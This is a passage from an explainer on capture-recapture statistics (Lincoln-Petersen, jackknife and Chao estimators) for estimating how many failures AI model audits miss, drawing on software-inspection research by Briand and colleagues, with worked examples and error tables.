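| Some failures are much easier to find | 19 | 19 | 13 | 25 | 28 |
| Auditors divide the topics between them | 20 | 15 | 2 | 33 | 150 |
| Engineers fix half of the first list before the second audit | 20 | 12 | 3 | 29 | 80 |
| Each auditor adds five different false alarms | 25 | 20 | 6 | 39 | 83 |

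In the third row, the auditors work independently, but 20 failures are obvious and 30 are obscure. Each auditor has an 80% chance of finding each obvious failure and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. Nearly all the overlap comes from obvious failures, so the audit looks almost complete even though half of the failures remain undiscovered. The same may have happened with the students who used *WeAudit*, since so many of them looked for racial and gender bias.

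One formula covers both unequal difficulty and differences between auditors. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each auditor finds a particular failure, and let a bar mean the average over all N failures. Then, approximately,

N̂ ≈ N × (p̄₁ × p̄₂) / (average of p₁ × p₂)

If the failures that are easy for one auditor to find are also easy for the other, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top and the estimate is too low. If each auditor easily finds what the other overlooks, the estimate is too high. The varied experience that helps a team find more failures can therefore also make its audit look less complete than it is. A team of similar people has a more dangerous problem, because it finds fewer failures and its audit looks more complete than it is.

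For a failure that neither auditor could ever notice, p₁ and p₂ are both zero. If there were 50 more failures like this, the estimate in the first row would still be 50. Capture–recapture can estimate only the number of failures that the auditors had some chance of finding.

Matching the lists also takes judgment. One auditor may write "wrong deadlines for two orders" and the other "wrong deadlines for clothing". The estimate is higher if these are counted as different failures than if they are counted as one. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues analyzed, two people went through the lists to merge duplicates. The faults there were known in advance, so false alarms were not a problem. Auditors of AI models have no list of known faults, so they should confirm each failure on new inputs before counting it.

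### Corrections for unequal difficulty

One correction is to estimate the obvious and obscure failures separately and add the estimates. In the third row of the table, the auditors would on average find 16 obvious failures each, with 12.8 in common, and three obscure ones each, with 0.3 in common. The estimates are 16 × 16 / 12.8 = 20 and 3 × 3 / 0.3 = 30, which add up to the correct total of 50. But with an average overlap of 0.3, the auditors have no obscure failure in common about 74% of the time, and the formula then divides by zero.

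Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, grouped faults by how many people had found them and tested the method on a text with planted spelling and grammar mistakes. As Briand and colleagues describe the results, the ordinary estimate of the number of faults was too low. Splitting the faults by whether more than 40% of readers had found them improved the estimate, but it was still too low. Separating the faults that only one reader had found made it too high.

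Other corrections use more auditors and count how many found each failure. Many failures with only one finder suggest that more remain. Let S be the number of different failures seen, k the number of auditors, f₁ the number of failures that exactly one auditor found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found. The simplest version of the jackknife estimator and a rival by the statistician Anne Chao are

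Jackknife: N̂ = S + f₁ × (k − 1)/k

Chao: N̂ = S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If four auditors find 40 failures, 16 of them found by only one auditor and 10 by exactly two, the jackknife gives an estimated total of 40 + 16 × 3/4 = 52 failures, and Chao's formula gives 40 + 16²/(2 × 10), or about 53.

These formulas allow for failures that differ in difficulty, but they don't correct for auditors who don't work independently. Suppose the auditors talk, and as a result eight of the 16 failures that had one finder now have two. The group has found no new failures, but f₁ drops to 8 and f₂ rises to 18, so the estimates fall to 46 and 42.

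### How accurate the corrections are

Briand and colleagues tested several estimators on eight documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected individually. Each document had 15 to 29 known faults. The researchers combined the inspectors' lists in every possible way to compare estimates from teams of different sizes with the true totals.

| Estimator | Typical error, two inspectors | Typical error, three inspectors |
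|---|---|---|
| Assumes equal faults and equal inspectors | −36% | −28% |
| Allows for differences between inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife, allows for differences between faults | −52% | −28% |

Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors and estimating the number of missed faults with the jackknife. Chao's formula was usually more accurate for small teams, but its estimates were occasionally far too high. Allowing for differences between faults helped more than allowing for differences between inspectors, perhaps because all the inspectors were experienced.

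Briand and colleagues tried correcting estimates for their typical error. For example, if the jackknife with two inspectors typically gives 48% of the true total, every estimate is divided by 0.48. This brought the average closer to the truth, but it was unreliable because the error varied from one document to another. Some estimates were still much too low, and others became much too high.

For auditors who share tools, the most relevant correction is one Ebrahimi proposed in 1997 for inspectors who collaborate or specialize. Briand and colleagues did not test it because their inspectors did neither. It is safer to prevent the problem by having auditors search separately at first, and to record which suggestions each auditor saw.

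Planting flaws, as Mills did, avoids the need for a second auditor. If the retailer plants 20 flaws in a test copy of its assistant and an auditor finds 16 of them, the auditor seems to find 80% of flaws. If the auditor also finds 12 real flaws, that rate suggests there are 15 in total, so three were missed. But Briand and colleagues cite an objection that planted flaws are usually easier to find than real ones. If the auditor finds only 40% of real flaws, there are 30 in total and 18 were missed.

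Investigator agents could make it inexpensive to use four auditors, but four runs of one agent are a poor substitute for four different people. The runs share the same training and instructions, so they will tend to find the same failures. Even forty copies of an agent that never tests for privacy failures could agree closely, and the estimate would include no privacy failures.
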